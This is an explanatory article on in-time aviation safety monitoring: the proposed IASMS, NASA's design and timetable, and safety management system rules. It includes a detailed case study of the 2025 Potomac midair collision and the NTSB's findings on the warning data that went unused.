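# In-time safety monitoring for increasingly autonomous air traffic

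## How aviation safety is reviewed today and what in-time monitoring would change

In-time safety monitoring means watching aircraft operations continuously and acting soon enough to prevent harm, which may mean within seconds, hours or a few days. Parts of aviation already work this way. For example, an airliner's collision avoidance system tracks nearby traffic and alerts the pilots within seconds. But most of the work that made airline travel safe is much slower. Airlines and regulators collect records from many flights, study them over months, and then change a rule, a training course or a piece of equipment to make later flights safer.

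In 2018 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, proposed adding a faster layer to that cycle, called the in-time aviation safety management system (IASMS). It would monitor the national airspace system (US airspace together with its airports, equipment, services, rules and people), estimate risk as conditions change, and recommend or start a response. NASA has been working out the details since, but nobody has built the full system. Much of the pressure to build it comes from drones, air taxis and other aircraft in which software does what a pilot used to do, because the slow cycle suits them badly.

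### From an event to a new procedure

Suppose crews arriving at one airport are repeatedly too high and too fast on final approach, though nobody gets hurt. Some of the pilots report this to the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a voluntary reporting scheme. The airline also routinely analyzes speed and altitude data from its aircraft's recorders, and this flight-data monitoring program, which US airlines call Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), picks out the same approaches. Both kinds of record then go, without names, into a shared database called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), where analysts can see whether other airlines have the same trouble at the same place. If they do, the fault probably lies in the arrival procedure and not in one airline's training. A working group studies the problem and proposes a fix. The Federal Aviation Administration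 (FAA), the US regulator, publishes a new procedure, the airlines train their crews on it, and analysts check the data to see whether the bad approaches have become rarer.

A recorder shows what the aircraft did, but only the crew can explain why, so safety reviews need both recordings and reports. *Collaboratively Innovating Safety Today* (2025), by the pilots' union ALPA, describes pilots as the source of the operational context behind safety events. Pilots will only supply that context if it can't hurt them, so all of these programs are nonpunitive. According to the National Academies' *In-Time Aviation Safety Management* (2018), people and companies can report frankly without fearing that the FAA will use the data to act against them. This has worked well enough that by about 2017 the FAA could look across data from carriers flying more than 80 percent of US commercial airline operations.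 ASIAS adds public data on traffic, weather and procedures, and airlines can use it to compare their records with the industry's.

The working group in the example would belong to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint body of government and industry. In February 1997, a White House commission challenged both to cut the accident rate by 80 percent in ten years, and that December a second commission recommended that they write a single safety plan together. They formed CAST in 1998 to cut the fatal accident rate of US airlines by 80 percent by 2007. Between 1998 and 2008, the fatality risk per million departures fell by 83 percent.

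The National Academies attribute the fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. It also measures fatality risk, whereas the goal concerned the rate of fatal accidents. Still, a fall of that size over a decade strongly suggests that slow review achieves something, and anyone proposing to add to the cycle has to take its very good record into account.

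After this success, there were few accidents left to learn from, and those few had little in common. CAST therefore turned to precursors, the measurable conditions that tend to come before an unsafe event, and to the reports and recordings in which analysts can find them. It aimed to cut fatality risk by a further 50 percent between 2010 and 2025.

The change of material did not fix the slow pace of review. According to the National Academies, systems such as FOQA and ASIAS typically need months to accumulate data and get it to airlines and regulators. It then takes more months, or years, to assess the data, identify the issue, develop a solution and publish it as a procedure or regulation. The cycle can also stall, as it did before the 2025 midair collision over Washington, when the warning data existed but nobody acted on it.

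### Who has to have a safety management system

Inside a single company the same loop takes the form of a safety management system (SMS), a formal process for finding hazards, controlling risk and checking that the controls work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, divides an SMS into four components:

- *Safety policy* settles who is accountable, what the objectives are and what resources the company will commit.
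- *Safety risk management* finds hazards, estimates the probability and severity of their consequences, and designs controls.
- *Safety assurance* checks in daily operation that the controls do what their designers expected.
- *Safety promotion* covers training and communication.

In the example of the fast approaches, a new speed limit on the arrival would be a risk control, and the later check of the flight data would be assurance. The National Academies observed in 2018 that the FAA's requirements set no time frame for a company to identify a risk or deal with it, so a company can comply even if it does both slowly.

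Part 5 of the US federal aviation regulations has required airlines to have an SMS since 2018 (Vertical Mag, *FAA issues final rule mandating SMS for part 135 operators*, 2024). The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to commuter and on-demand carriers, commercial air tours and certain manufacturers. According to *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS*, from the aircraft electronics trade association AEA, the manufacturers covered are those that build a product under a design approval they hold or license, and those that license their approved design to another company for production. The extension affects many small businesses. NBAA (2024), the business aviation association, counted almost 1,850 commuter and on-demand operators and more than 700 air tour providers, some of them with a single pilot. Each commuter and on-demand operator must send the FAA a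 declaration of compliance by 28 May 2027, and NATA's *Member Update* warns that the SMS must be in operation before the declaration is sent. Airports come under separate rules, and 270 of the 517 certificated US airports must have an SMS, according to Ellis, Vincent and colleagues' *An In-time Aviation Safety Management System (IASMS) Concept of Operations* for airports.

The international standard, Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, changed on 26 November 2026. Under the text in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), countries must require an SMS from:

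- operators of aeroplanes and helicopters in international commercial air transport;
- certified operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights;
- approved maintenance organizations that serve either group;
- training organizations whose work exposes them to the risks of aircraft operation;
- organizations that design or manufacture aircraft, engines or propellers;
- air traffic service providers;
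- certified aerodromes and heliports.

The standard now also covers operators of remotely piloted aircraft, their maintenance organizations and heliports. Private international operators of large or jet aeroplanes follow criteria set by the country of registry. A country that can't or won't comply with the standard may instead notify ICAO of the difference. National regulators still decide what to require of drone companies that operate only domestically, although ICAO now recommends that countries periodically consider extending SMS to further sectors.

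### Why drones, air taxis and automation strain the cycle

The periodic review cycle depends on conditions that airlines happen to meet. They fly millions of similar flights through airspace that controllers watch, their aircraft record a great deal of data, and the professional crews on board can report what went wrong.

Much of the data behind today's safety reviews is missing for increasingly autonomous aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to file an ASAP report about the flight. Small drones mostly fly below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace, and the FAA built its surveillance for controlled airspace, so much of the traffic data ASIAS uses is missing there. A new air taxi design doesn't have years of recorded flights to analyze. Its software may also change before a review that takes a year or two is finished, so analysts could end up studying a version that no longer flies.

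General aviation, which is mostly private and small-aircraft flying, gives some idea of how the cycle performs outside the airlines. In the United States it had 219 fatal accidents and 347 deaths in 2016, while airline accidents killed 11 people from 2010 to 2014. Only 56 general aviation operators were contributing to ASIAS by July 2017. Small aircraft and amateur pilots explain much of the gap in deaths, so the comparison doesn't show that better data would close it. Still, the airlines' safety record is a poor guide to the safety of other kinds of operators.

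Then there is labor. NASA published its own concept for an IASMS in 2021. In it, Ellis, Krois and colleagues (*A Concept of Operations (ConOps) and Design Considerations*) described current operations as labor-intensive and hard to scale up to large numbers of urban flights. People read the reports, people run the meetings, and people decide what to do. *Process Flow Modeling for an In-Time Aviation Safety Management System* puts the aim of an IASMS in just these terms, as automating the monitoring, assessment and mitigation that staff now carry out by hand in an SMS. (A mitigation is any action that lowers a risk, such as delaying a flight, changing its route or landing.)

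The National Academies identified three kinds of newcomer as especially relevant: uncrewed aircraft, small aircraft that carry passengers on demand, and commercial space launches. More recent NASA work makes a similar case. Krois (2025) argued in *An In-time Aviation Safety Management System Concept of Operations and Modernization* that the growing complexity of aircraft, missions and operations calls for increasingly automated safety systems. Neogi (2026) linked uncrewed aircraft, air taxis and automation to a need for predictive tools and real-time monitoring in *NASA Aeronautics Safety Research and Development*.

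Proponents of in-time monitoring don't dwell on the fact that it will be hardest to calibrate for operators of the newest aircraft, who also have the strongest case for using it. Predicting trouble requires a good picture of normal operation, and the newest aircraft have the least data on it.

### What the National Academies proposed

NASA was already planning a similar system, which it called "real-time system-wide safety assurance", and it asked the National Academies for a research agenda. A committee led by Kenneth Hylander of the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit safety organization, met four times in 2017. The committee supported the idea but changed most of the name.

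The National Academies committee replaced "real-time" with "in-time" because people take "real-time" to mean "at the same moment". That meaning fits collision avoidance but not a search through several days of operations for a trend that no single moment reveals, and the committee wanted the same system to do both. "In-time" means only that the answer arrives while it can still help. The committee also replaced "assurance" with "management" because, in ICAO's usage, assurance is only the part of a safety management system (SMS) that checks whether the rest is working, and it concluded that NASA's vision needed the more comprehensive approach of an SMS.

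The committee described a system that continuously monitors, assesses and mitigates. It monitors by collecting data on aircraft, air traffic management, airports, weather and the people operating them. It assesses the data second by second, minute by minute and hour by hour to catch rapid changes, and over days to catch slower ones. These assessments take into account how systems and operators normally perform, how often past deviations occurred and what they led to, and how much failure the airspace can tolerate. The system mitigates by recommending an action or starting one.

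The most ambitious part of the description is that the system should find risk arising from a "confluence of factors, none of which by itself would be noteworthy". At the airport with the fast approaches, for example, the tailwind one afternoon might be a little stronger than forecast, though within limits. Controllers are giving shorter routings to keep traffic moving, as they often do, and one inbound aircraft is heavy and slow to lose speed. No existing alarm would sound for any of these, and a dispatcher would be right to ignore each one individually. Together they make a bad approach likely for that flight, and somebody could warn the crew before the descent begins. The periodic cycle can show afterwards that the combination is dangerous, but it cannot detect the combination as it occurs.

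An IASMS would not try to predict or respond to emergencies caused by sudden catastrophic equipment failure, such as an engine bursting through its casing or a landing gear collapsing. It also would not recommend changes that take weeks or longer, such as changes to pilot training, operating procedures, equipment design, or the content of scheduled maintenance checks. The existing cycle would still handle those, though the people responsible for them could use the system's findings. Because the limit depends on how long a change takes, an IASMS could still advise repairing a particular system before an aircraft's next departure, or resetting it in flight. The committee also wanted analysts to study the IASMS's own output over months and add newly discovered risks to the list it checks.

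The system would usually advise a person. The National Academies accepted that designers might let it act on its own in some cases, "when urgent action is required", but did not say what counts as urgent, which risks qualify or who is responsible for a mistaken action. These omissions matter because a recommendation is less useful when a person has less time to act on it.

| | Periodic safety management | In-time safety management |
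|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | Months to gather data, then more months or years to publish a change | Seconds to days |
| Data | Stored flight recordings and written reports, pooled without names | Live and recent data on aircraft, traffic, weather, airports and ground systems, compared with past performance |
| Unit of analysis | A type of event across many flights | The condition of a particular flight, aircraft or area, now or over the coming days |
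| Action | New procedure, training, equipment or regulation | Delay, reroute, repair before departure, maneuver or land |
| Who decides | Regulators, airline managers and joint committees | A pilot, controller, dispatcher or remote operator; in urgent cases the system |

The last row may describe the largest change. When analysts draw a wrong conclusion from pooled data, a working group, a regulator and several airlines can all object before that conclusion affects an aircraft. An in-time system omits most of those checks so that it can respond faster.

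### NASA's design: many small services

The Academies put a detailed concept of operations, a document that says what a system covers and how it would work, at the top of their research list. NASA's answer does not look like a single machine. Ellis and colleagues assemble the system from what they call services, functions and capabilities:

- A *service* supplies information to users who subscribe to it. Examples are wind forecasts, predictions of remaining battery life, and estimates of the risk to people on the ground.
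- A *function* is a process or action that combines streams of information, as an autopilot or a navigation system does.
- A *capability* uses sensors and models to produce and check information for the services and functions. Examples on board an aircraft are a monitor of the radio link and a planner that works out what to do if something fails.

Each building block deals with one risk or a family of related risks. This principle matters more than the labels, which have loose boundaries. *Tracing NASA Contributions toward Aviation Safety Stakeholder Guidance* (Vidrine, Infeld and colleagues, 2025) allows one item to fit several places in the architecture. It says that the choice of building blocks depends on the operation, the operator and the level of autonomy, with some services covering a small fleet and others the entire airspace. A small drone operator might need a weather service,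 a battery monitor and a check that the aircraft stays inside its approved airspace, while an airline would need a different set.

In operation, the monitoring step collects data, checks its quality, merges it and distributes it. Merging is difficult because the sources update at different rates, arrive with different delays and have different resolutions. For example, a wind measurement may be ten minutes old while an aircraft position is half a second old. The assessment step then detects, diagnoses and predicts hazards. It can run on the aircraft, at the ground control station, or at a supplemental data service, an outside company that sells risk data to drone operators. In the mitigation step, either the system acts automatically when a value crosses a set threshold, or a person follows a procedure, perhaps with software suggesting options. The system then checks whether the action worked.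 Vidrine and colleagues list "assure" as a fourth step alongside monitor, assess and mitigate.

Ellis and colleagues gave examples of how this would work for particular risks, ranging from advice for flight planners to automated control of the aircraft. For bad weather, the system checks the flight plan against current and forecast conditions before departure, and pilots' weather reports update the plan. For mechanical trouble, health monitors track battery power and motor performance throughout the flight. For other traffic, an onboard system warns of a conflict, works out a maneuver, and flies it while transmitting its actions to other aircraft and the traffic service.

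How much in-time monitoring an operation needs depends, in their scheme, on four things: how many aircraft each pilot handles, how predictable the surroundings are, whether the airspace is reserved or shared with conventional traffic, and whether people or software deal with the unexpected. In 2021 they placed existing drone operations at the simple end of all four, with a remote pilot controlling each aircraft and an observer watching it. As the first three become more demanding, they argue, software has to handle more of the unexpected events. They also warn that a human supervisor kept in reserve may find it difficult to step in when time is short.

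The NASA paper goes further than the Academies did on two points. It extends the time scale to weeks and months, so that mining old FOQA records counts as part of the system. The Academies stopped at days (apart from the outer loop), which is a more useful boundary because a definition that includes periodic review no longer distinguishes in-time monitoring from current practice. The NASA paper also says that the system could discover "unknown-unknowns", risks that neither the designers nor the software can recognize in advance. The support for this is thin. The paper says only that one could hypothesize that the safeguards would be comprehensive enough to catch such risks.

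The Flight Safety Foundation's *IASMS Research Roadmap* (2023), which NASA funded, has the system cover two of the four components of the existing SMS framework, risk management and assurance. People remain responsible for safety policy and promotion. The roadmap sets out research needs in five-year steps toward 2045 and partly answers the question of authority that the Academies left open. The Academies allowed the system to act without human approval in some urgent cases, but the roadmap's research for 2035 to 2040 is meant to support an environment where software manages most airspace and "interventions for safety are routinely initiated without human approval".

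### The timetable and the obstacles

NASA's original plan had three stages, which the National Academies called a reasonable estimate of how long the work would take:

- *2015–2025:* monitoring and alerting tools for limited settings, such as one class of aircraft near one airport, with decision support for simple, low-risk operations like small drones over empty land.
- *2025–2035:* predictive tools available across the whole airspace, which help people and machines choose a response in more complex operations.
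- *2035–2045:* fully integrated detection of threats, with many aircraft and ground systems planning and carrying out responses in real time.

The first of these periods is over. Individual services have been tested in flight, but in 2025 Vidrine and colleagues described the project as being in an early phase of concept and technology development, and NASA's *System-Wide Safety Project Description*, updated in June 2026, describes the agency as still developing the concept and requirements. Krois's 2025 slides show a similar sequence of stages on a timeline that now runs to 2050.

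The National Academies listed fourteen challenges, thirteen technical and one economic, and several concern data. An IASMS has to combine sources of very uneven quality, and existing algorithms and computing systems could not do that at the speed and volume required. Information on how pilots and controllers are performing is often unavailable in time, or at all, partly for reasons of privacy. Periodic reviews protect people by removing their names, which does little harm to the analysis because ten thousand approaches can be studied without knowing who flew them. An in-time system has to warn a particular flight, and anyone who knows the flight can find out who is flying it. The committee asked for faster ways to remove identities while keeping the operational detail, and for unions, airlines, manufacturers and the FAA to agree that those methods are good enough.

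Other problems arise after the system detects a risk. Many risks have no mitigation that works in the time available, so an operator could receive a good prediction and be unable to act on it. An action might also create a new danger, such as when rerouting an aircraft around a storm puts it in somebody else's airspace. Operators who distrust the alerts will ignore them. In 2018, there was no accepted way to certify software this complex, particularly if it keeps adapting after approval and can give different outputs for the same input.

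The economic challenge is that much of the data would require new equipment on aircraft and on the ground, and airlines are already so safe that the extra benefit may not seem worth the cost. The National Academies thought widespread use unlikely "unless and until regulatory mandates are issued". Newer companies told the Flight Safety Foundation that slow safety assurance processes and missing policy already make near-term investment hard to justify, and that without this investment there may be little interest in planning anything more advanced. At a workshop at NASA's Langley Research Center in January 2023, five years after the Academies' report, participants from across the industry were still asking for a clear and compelling statement of the problem an IASMS would solve, which they could show to the executives who would have to pay for it.

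## The 2025 Washington midair collision: warning data that was not acted on

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile southeast of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport and fell into the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. PSA Airlines was flying the jet in from Wichita as American Airlines flight 5342, and the helicopter's pilot was taking an annual evaluation with night vision goggles.

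The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates aviation accidents, spent a year on the case. Its press release, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), calls it the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001. The accident is a good test of safety monitoring at both long and short time scales. It happened despite years of records showing helicopters and airplanes passing too close together near this airport, and despite alerts in both the control tower and the jet's cockpit in the last half minute.

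The layout of the airspace created the danger. Helicopters followed Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac with a ceiling of 200 feet, and airplanes landing on runway 33 descended across it. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal glidepath, and closer if it drifted toward the middle of the river. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, though three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed it did. In practice, controllers relied on visual separation, in which a helicopter pilot reports seeing the airplane and takes responsibility for avoiding it, with no minimum distance required.

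### What the records held before the accident

The records included 85 reports from airline pilots of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, roughly 18 a year. Controllers and others filed more through separate schemes, so NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy put the total at more than 18 a year in her February 2026 testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. One pilot landing on runway 33 described a helicopter whose crew confirmed they had the airplane in sight and then seemed to turn right into its path.

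Other records came from radar and aircraft equipment. The FAA's Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) program automatically scans radar data for aircraft that come near each other. It scores each encounter by how close the aircraft are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are closing, and sends those that cross a threshold to a reviewer. The Performance Data Analysis and Reporting System (PDARS) joins radar data into complete flight paths, and the FAA used it mostly to study efficiency. Data also came from the jets' collision avoidance systems, which can issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed.

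The counts below come from the final accident report, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| Source | What it counted near the airport | Count | Main parties with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports | Close calls with helicopters, Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 (about 18 a year) | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes, Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 (2.1 a year) | FAA air traffic branch, ASIAS |
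| Controllers' mandatory reports | The same, Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 (8.2 a year) | FAA air traffic branch, ASIAS |
| Army near-miss reports | Near misses, Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |
| Airline flight recorders | Resolution advisories caused by helicopters, 2021–2024 | 78 (1.6 a month) | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Ground receivers | Resolution advisories caused by any aircraft, Apr 2023–Mar 2025 | 366 (15.3 a month) | FAA air traffic branch; others on request or for a fee |
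| ARIA | Helicopter and commercial airplane within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 (390 a month) | FAA air traffic branch, ASIAS |
| PDARS | Airplane within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4, Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 4,067 (65.6 a month) | FAA air traffic branch |
| PDARS | The same, within 500 feet | 348 (5.6 a month) | FAA air traffic branch |
| PDARS | Helicopters above the altitude limit at least once on the northern part of Route 4, Jan 2024–Jan 2025 | 260 of 523 flights (49%) | FAA air traffic branch |

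(The PDARS monthly averages imply 62 months of data, fewer than the 86 in the period, so some months must be missing.)

Two permitted errors explain the altitude figure. Army and FAA standards both let a pilot stray 100 feet from the intended altitude, and a helicopter's barometric altimeter can be wrong by more than 100 feet and still meet its specifications. Careful pilots in airworthy helicopters would therefore regularly exceed a 200-foot ceiling. The accident crew probably saw a reading about 100 feet too low. They believed they were under the limit when they hit the jet at about 278 feet.

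### The 15,214 close encounters

Homendy announced the best-known figure, 15,214, on 11 March 2025, and FlightGlobal quoted her as saying that it came from "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time". The final report shows that it came from radar data. ASIAS analysts counted every time a helicopter and an airplane came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, in 944,179 commercial operations over 39 months. Dividing 15,214 by 39 gives the 390 a month in the table, so the two figures describe the same events, not separate warnings.

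The 15,214 encounters mainly show how often the layout of the airspace put helicopters and airliners close together, and 96 percent of them happened while the airplane was arriving. They shouldn't all be counted as near misses, because a helicopter that flew Route 4 exactly as charted, under an airplane its pilot could see, would often have come within those limits. The radar data doesn't show when visual separation was in use. Only 85 of the encounters were closer than 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically, though that is still about two a month.

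The other counts differ because each program chose its own distances, dates and flights. Ground receivers picked up about 15 resolution advisories a month, including those set off by other airplanes, while the airlines' recorders showed 1.6 a month caused by helicopters. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in 123 of the 366 advisories from the ground receivers. In 56 of those it was a helicopter, nearly always one owned by a police or medical operator, so these data provide little information about Army helicopters. Counts based on similar definitions are closer. ASIAS found 5.4 encounters a month within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically, and PDARS found 5.6 within 500 feet.

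The FAA had no standard definition of "too close" for comparing airports or tracking one airport over time. According to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), the early estimates conflicted, and the NTSB had to set up a special group to sort them out.

The rate of resolution advisories did allow comparison between airports, but it left out the lowest part of the approach, where the collision happened, because collision avoidance systems don't issue these advisories close to the ground. It also mixed helicopter encounters with all other traffic. By this measure Reagan National looked safe, with 13.9 advisories per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7, and it ranked 114th of 257 airports. Traffic advisories, a milder warning, do work at lower altitudes, and recorders logged 111 a month caused by helicopters, though about half the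 airliners using the airport weren't set up to record them.

### Why nobody put the records together

The FAA's air traffic branch, the Air Traffic Organization, had access to nearly all of these sources. It had not used PDARS to track close encounters or altitude violations. ARIA sent it 874 individual cases around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They did not normally search pilots' and controllers' voluntary reports, and they classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision. In 2022 the FAA started a process for analyzing such encounters in bulk to find their causes. It stopped using the process after three months to revise it, and had still not introduced it nationally when the NTSB finished its report.

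PSA had a safety management system and reviewed its pilots' reports, but it had no access to the ARIA or PDARS encounter data. Its own submissions took three to six months to appear in the ASIAS dashboards. PSA required its pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic advisories, so they did not have to report a conflict in the last 900 feet of a descent. Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off an alarm in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures once it found out.

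The Army had the least information. Military flights made up 79 percent of the helicopter traffic on the routes, but the Army took no part in ASIAS and had no program for analyzing its helicopters' flight data. Pentagon policy required such a program, and an Army official told the NTSB that nobody had funded it. No pilot in the brigade had filed a hazard report in the year before the accident. Pilots said they were comfortable raising concerns with their commanders, so fear doesn't seem to explain the lack of reports. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

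At the FAA, by contrast, people did report hazards, but managers did little about them. Some staff feared retaliation. One specialist would talk to investigators only after her retirement was final. At the NTSB's hearing, officials had to seat managers away from their subordinates because they worried that the managers might influence their subordinates' answers. The NTSB concluded that the air traffic branch had not followed the principles of its own safety management system.

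Tower controllers gave the clearest warning. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group and proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 next to the airport. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why it was not adopted. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it uses that word for places on the ground. FAA rules required an annual review of the chart, but the agency could produce no record of one.

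Another proposal, to lower the arrival rate, might have reduced the use of runway 33. Controllers sent arriving jets there to make room for departures, because arrivals were reaching the airport closer together than the agreed four miles about 40 percent of the time. The regional approach control facility asked for the lower rate in 2023, but its manager told investigators that the request never reached higher levels because it was "too political".

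### The last two minutes

On the night of the accident, one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. The tower had enough staff to split the job, but the supervisor had not done so. The controller later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had ten aircraft. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had twelve. Airplanes and helicopters used separate frequencies, so their pilots could hear the controller but not each other.

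About two minutes before impact, with the aircraft 6.5 nautical miles apart, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet, a CRJ, was circling to runway 33. Because of poor reception, the crew did not hear the word "circling". The instructor pilot answered almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. The NTSB concluded that the instructor pilot had probably identified the wrong airplane. Several sets of lights were visible to the south, and only 5 to 7 percent of northbound arrivals landed on runway 33, so he had good reason to expect a jet heading straight for runway 1. The controller meant to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter as well, but never did.

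A conflict alert, an automatic warning that two aircraft may be on converging paths, went off in the tower about 25 seconds before impact, while the controller was talking to another helicopter. About six seconds later he asked the Black Hawk crew whether they had the CRJ in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said he had the airplane in sight. A few seconds before the collision he told his pilot to come left, probably thinking the controller wanted more room for the airplanes approaching runway 1.

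The jet's collision avoidance system had announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact. The captain was turning to line up with the runway at about 450 feet, and the first officer was also busy. Airline procedure required them to look for the other aircraft but not to maneuver on this warning alone. The helicopter was ahead of them against a background of city lights and hardly seemed to move, because an aircraft on a collision course stays in nearly the same place in the windshield. They saw it about one second before the collision. The system never issued an instruction to climb because it was designed to withhold such instructions, called resolution advisories, below 900 feet during a descent, where they often interrupt normal landings.

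The NTSB faulted the controller for not sending both crews a standard safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend. It also found that the tower's equipment made his job harder. Conflict alerts were audible during 18 of his transmissions in the last half hour, though some of these were the same alert continuing. Three algorithms can trigger a conflict alert, and all three produced the same sound and display however severe the danger was. Earlier research that Homendy cites estimated that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts are a nuisance. Controllers can be much slower to notice a problem without an alert. Crutchfield and colleagues found in 2021 that expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. Much of that range exceeds the time between the tower alert and the collision.

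### What better cockpit alerts would have given the crews

The NTSB simulated the accident with other equipment. Much of that equipment uses Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), in which an aircraft broadcasts its position (ADS-B Out) and other aircraft with a receiver can pick it up (ADS-B In). The jet had no ADS-B In. The Black Hawk's transponder was capable of ADS-B Out, but incorrect settings kept it from broadcasting. ACAS X in the table is the next generation of airborne collision avoidance systems.

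| Seconds before collision | Alert | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Jet: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", using ADS-B In | Simulated |
| 48 | Helicopter: traffic alert on the pilots' tablets | Simulated; the crew probably weren't watching them |
| 35 | Jet: second spoken alert, now at two miles | Simulated |
| About 27 | Jet: traffic advisory from ACAS X | Simulated |
| About 25 | Tower: conflict alert | Yes |
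| 19 | Jet: "Traffic, traffic" | Yes |
| None | Jet: resolution advisory | Withheld at low altitude |

The jet's crew would mainly have gained 40 more seconds and a direction in which to look. The first alert would have come before the busiest part of the turn. That still might not have been enough, because the crew would have had to find the helicopter among the city lights or ask the controller about it, and rules against maneuvering on the alert alone would still have applied. The simulation also assumes that the jet had the helicopter's position, which would have had to come from a source other than the helicopter's own broadcast.

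A resolution advisory would have been far more useful, since PSA trained its pilots to obey one immediately. The current version of ACAS X would also have withheld the advisory. When the NTSB changed the software to issue resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the simulated risk of a near midair collision fell by more than 90 percent. This is the strongest evidence that faster monitoring could have prevented the collision, but it depends on a setting that nobody has yet approved. The designers chose the current limit to avoid nuisance alarms. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether it can lower the limit safely and, if so, to require ACAS X with the lower limit on all aircraft that must carry a collision avoidance system.

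The helicopter crew carried tablets that could display nearby traffic. Army pilots said they rarely looked at the tablets on these routes because flying so low took all their attention, and they couldn't hear the alerts through their helmets. A helicopter version of ACAS X, which was still in development, would have cut the simulated risk by more than half, using displays and sounds built into the cockpit.

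### Would in-time monitoring have prevented it?

The case for in-time monitoring is weakest on timescales of days to months. Some data was missing, especially the Army's, but the FAA already had enough to see the problem, and analyzing it required no new technology. ASIAS gave the NTSB encounter counts in the days and weeks after the accident, so it could have produced similar counts earlier if someone had asked. Cutting PSA's six-month delay to a day would have made little difference, because controllers had been asking the FAA to move the route since a near miss in 2013.

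ARIA complicates the case for an IASMS, the continuous monitoring system that the National Academies proposed. ARIA already monitored traffic automatically, scored the risk and passed on the worst cases, but the people who received them did not treat them as evidence of a collision hazard. An IASMS would also judge risk partly by comparing current operations with normal ones. Because close passes were normal at Reagan National, software trained on the airport's traffic might well have failed to flag them, much as the controllers and helicopter crews had come to accept them.

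Monitoring over minutes or hours looks more promising. It was dark, helicopters were using Route 4, one controller was doing two jobs, and jets were being sent to runway 33 because arrivals were too close together. None of these conditions was unusual alone, but the National Academies wanted an IASMS to catch this kind of combination. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists among the causes the lack of any process for assessing such risks in real time. A warning could have prompted the supervisor to split the two jobs between controllers or hold the helicopter until the jet had landed.

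He would still have had to agree with it. He had a list of seven factors to weigh before combining the two positions, and he told investigators that he had seen no need to separate them. The NTSB thought that long hours on duty had probably made him less attentive. A good tool might have helped with that. But holding helicopters takes time and adds work, which is why controllers had come to depend on visual separation.

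Better cockpit alerts might well have prevented this collision, and a warning to the supervisor might have too. There is little reason to think faster data analysis would have prevented it unless the FAA had also responded differently. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the placement of the route first, then the failure to review it and to act on recommendations. It lists poor data sharing and the limits of the cockpit alerts as contributing factors. The most reliable fix was to keep helicopters off that part of Route 4 whenever airplanes were using runway 33, which required no monitoring.

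### What the FAA, the Army and Congress have done since

The NTSB asked for that restriction in an urgent recommendation on 11 March 2025. The FAA had already limited helicopter traffic after the accident, and it removed the segment from its charts three days after the recommendation. By January 2026 it had decided to remove Routes 4 and 6 entirely and had changed other helicopter routes and zones around Washington. It had also temporarily lowered the airport's arrival rate and announced a single safety management system for the whole agency.

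The FAA then used PDARS, collision avoidance alerts and near-miss reports to look for dangerous helicopter routes at other airports. It could have run much the same analysis before the accident. The published study left out Reagan National. The FAA told the NTSB in January 2026 that it had examined that airport separately, but had not handed over the results when the NTSB completed its report.

The NTSB made 50 further recommendations in January 2026, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. Several would make monitoring faster or more useful:

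- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them.
- It should tell operators promptly when their aircraft are involved in a near miss or set off a resolution advisory.
- Tower supervisors should get a tool for assessing risk during a shift, and conflict alerts should show how serious a conflict is.
- Aircraft that must broadcast their position should also carry ADS-B In, with alerts that the crew can hear.
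- The Army should analyze its helicopters' flight data and give flight safety its own staff and budget.

The Army warned its Black Hawk pilots about altimeter errors in August 2025 and told them to stay 50 feet below any maximum altitude. It also ordered a one-time check of transponders. For the wider reform, Price notes that a 2024 directive gave the Army until September 2026 to write its new safety management system into regulations and until the end of 2030 to comply fully.

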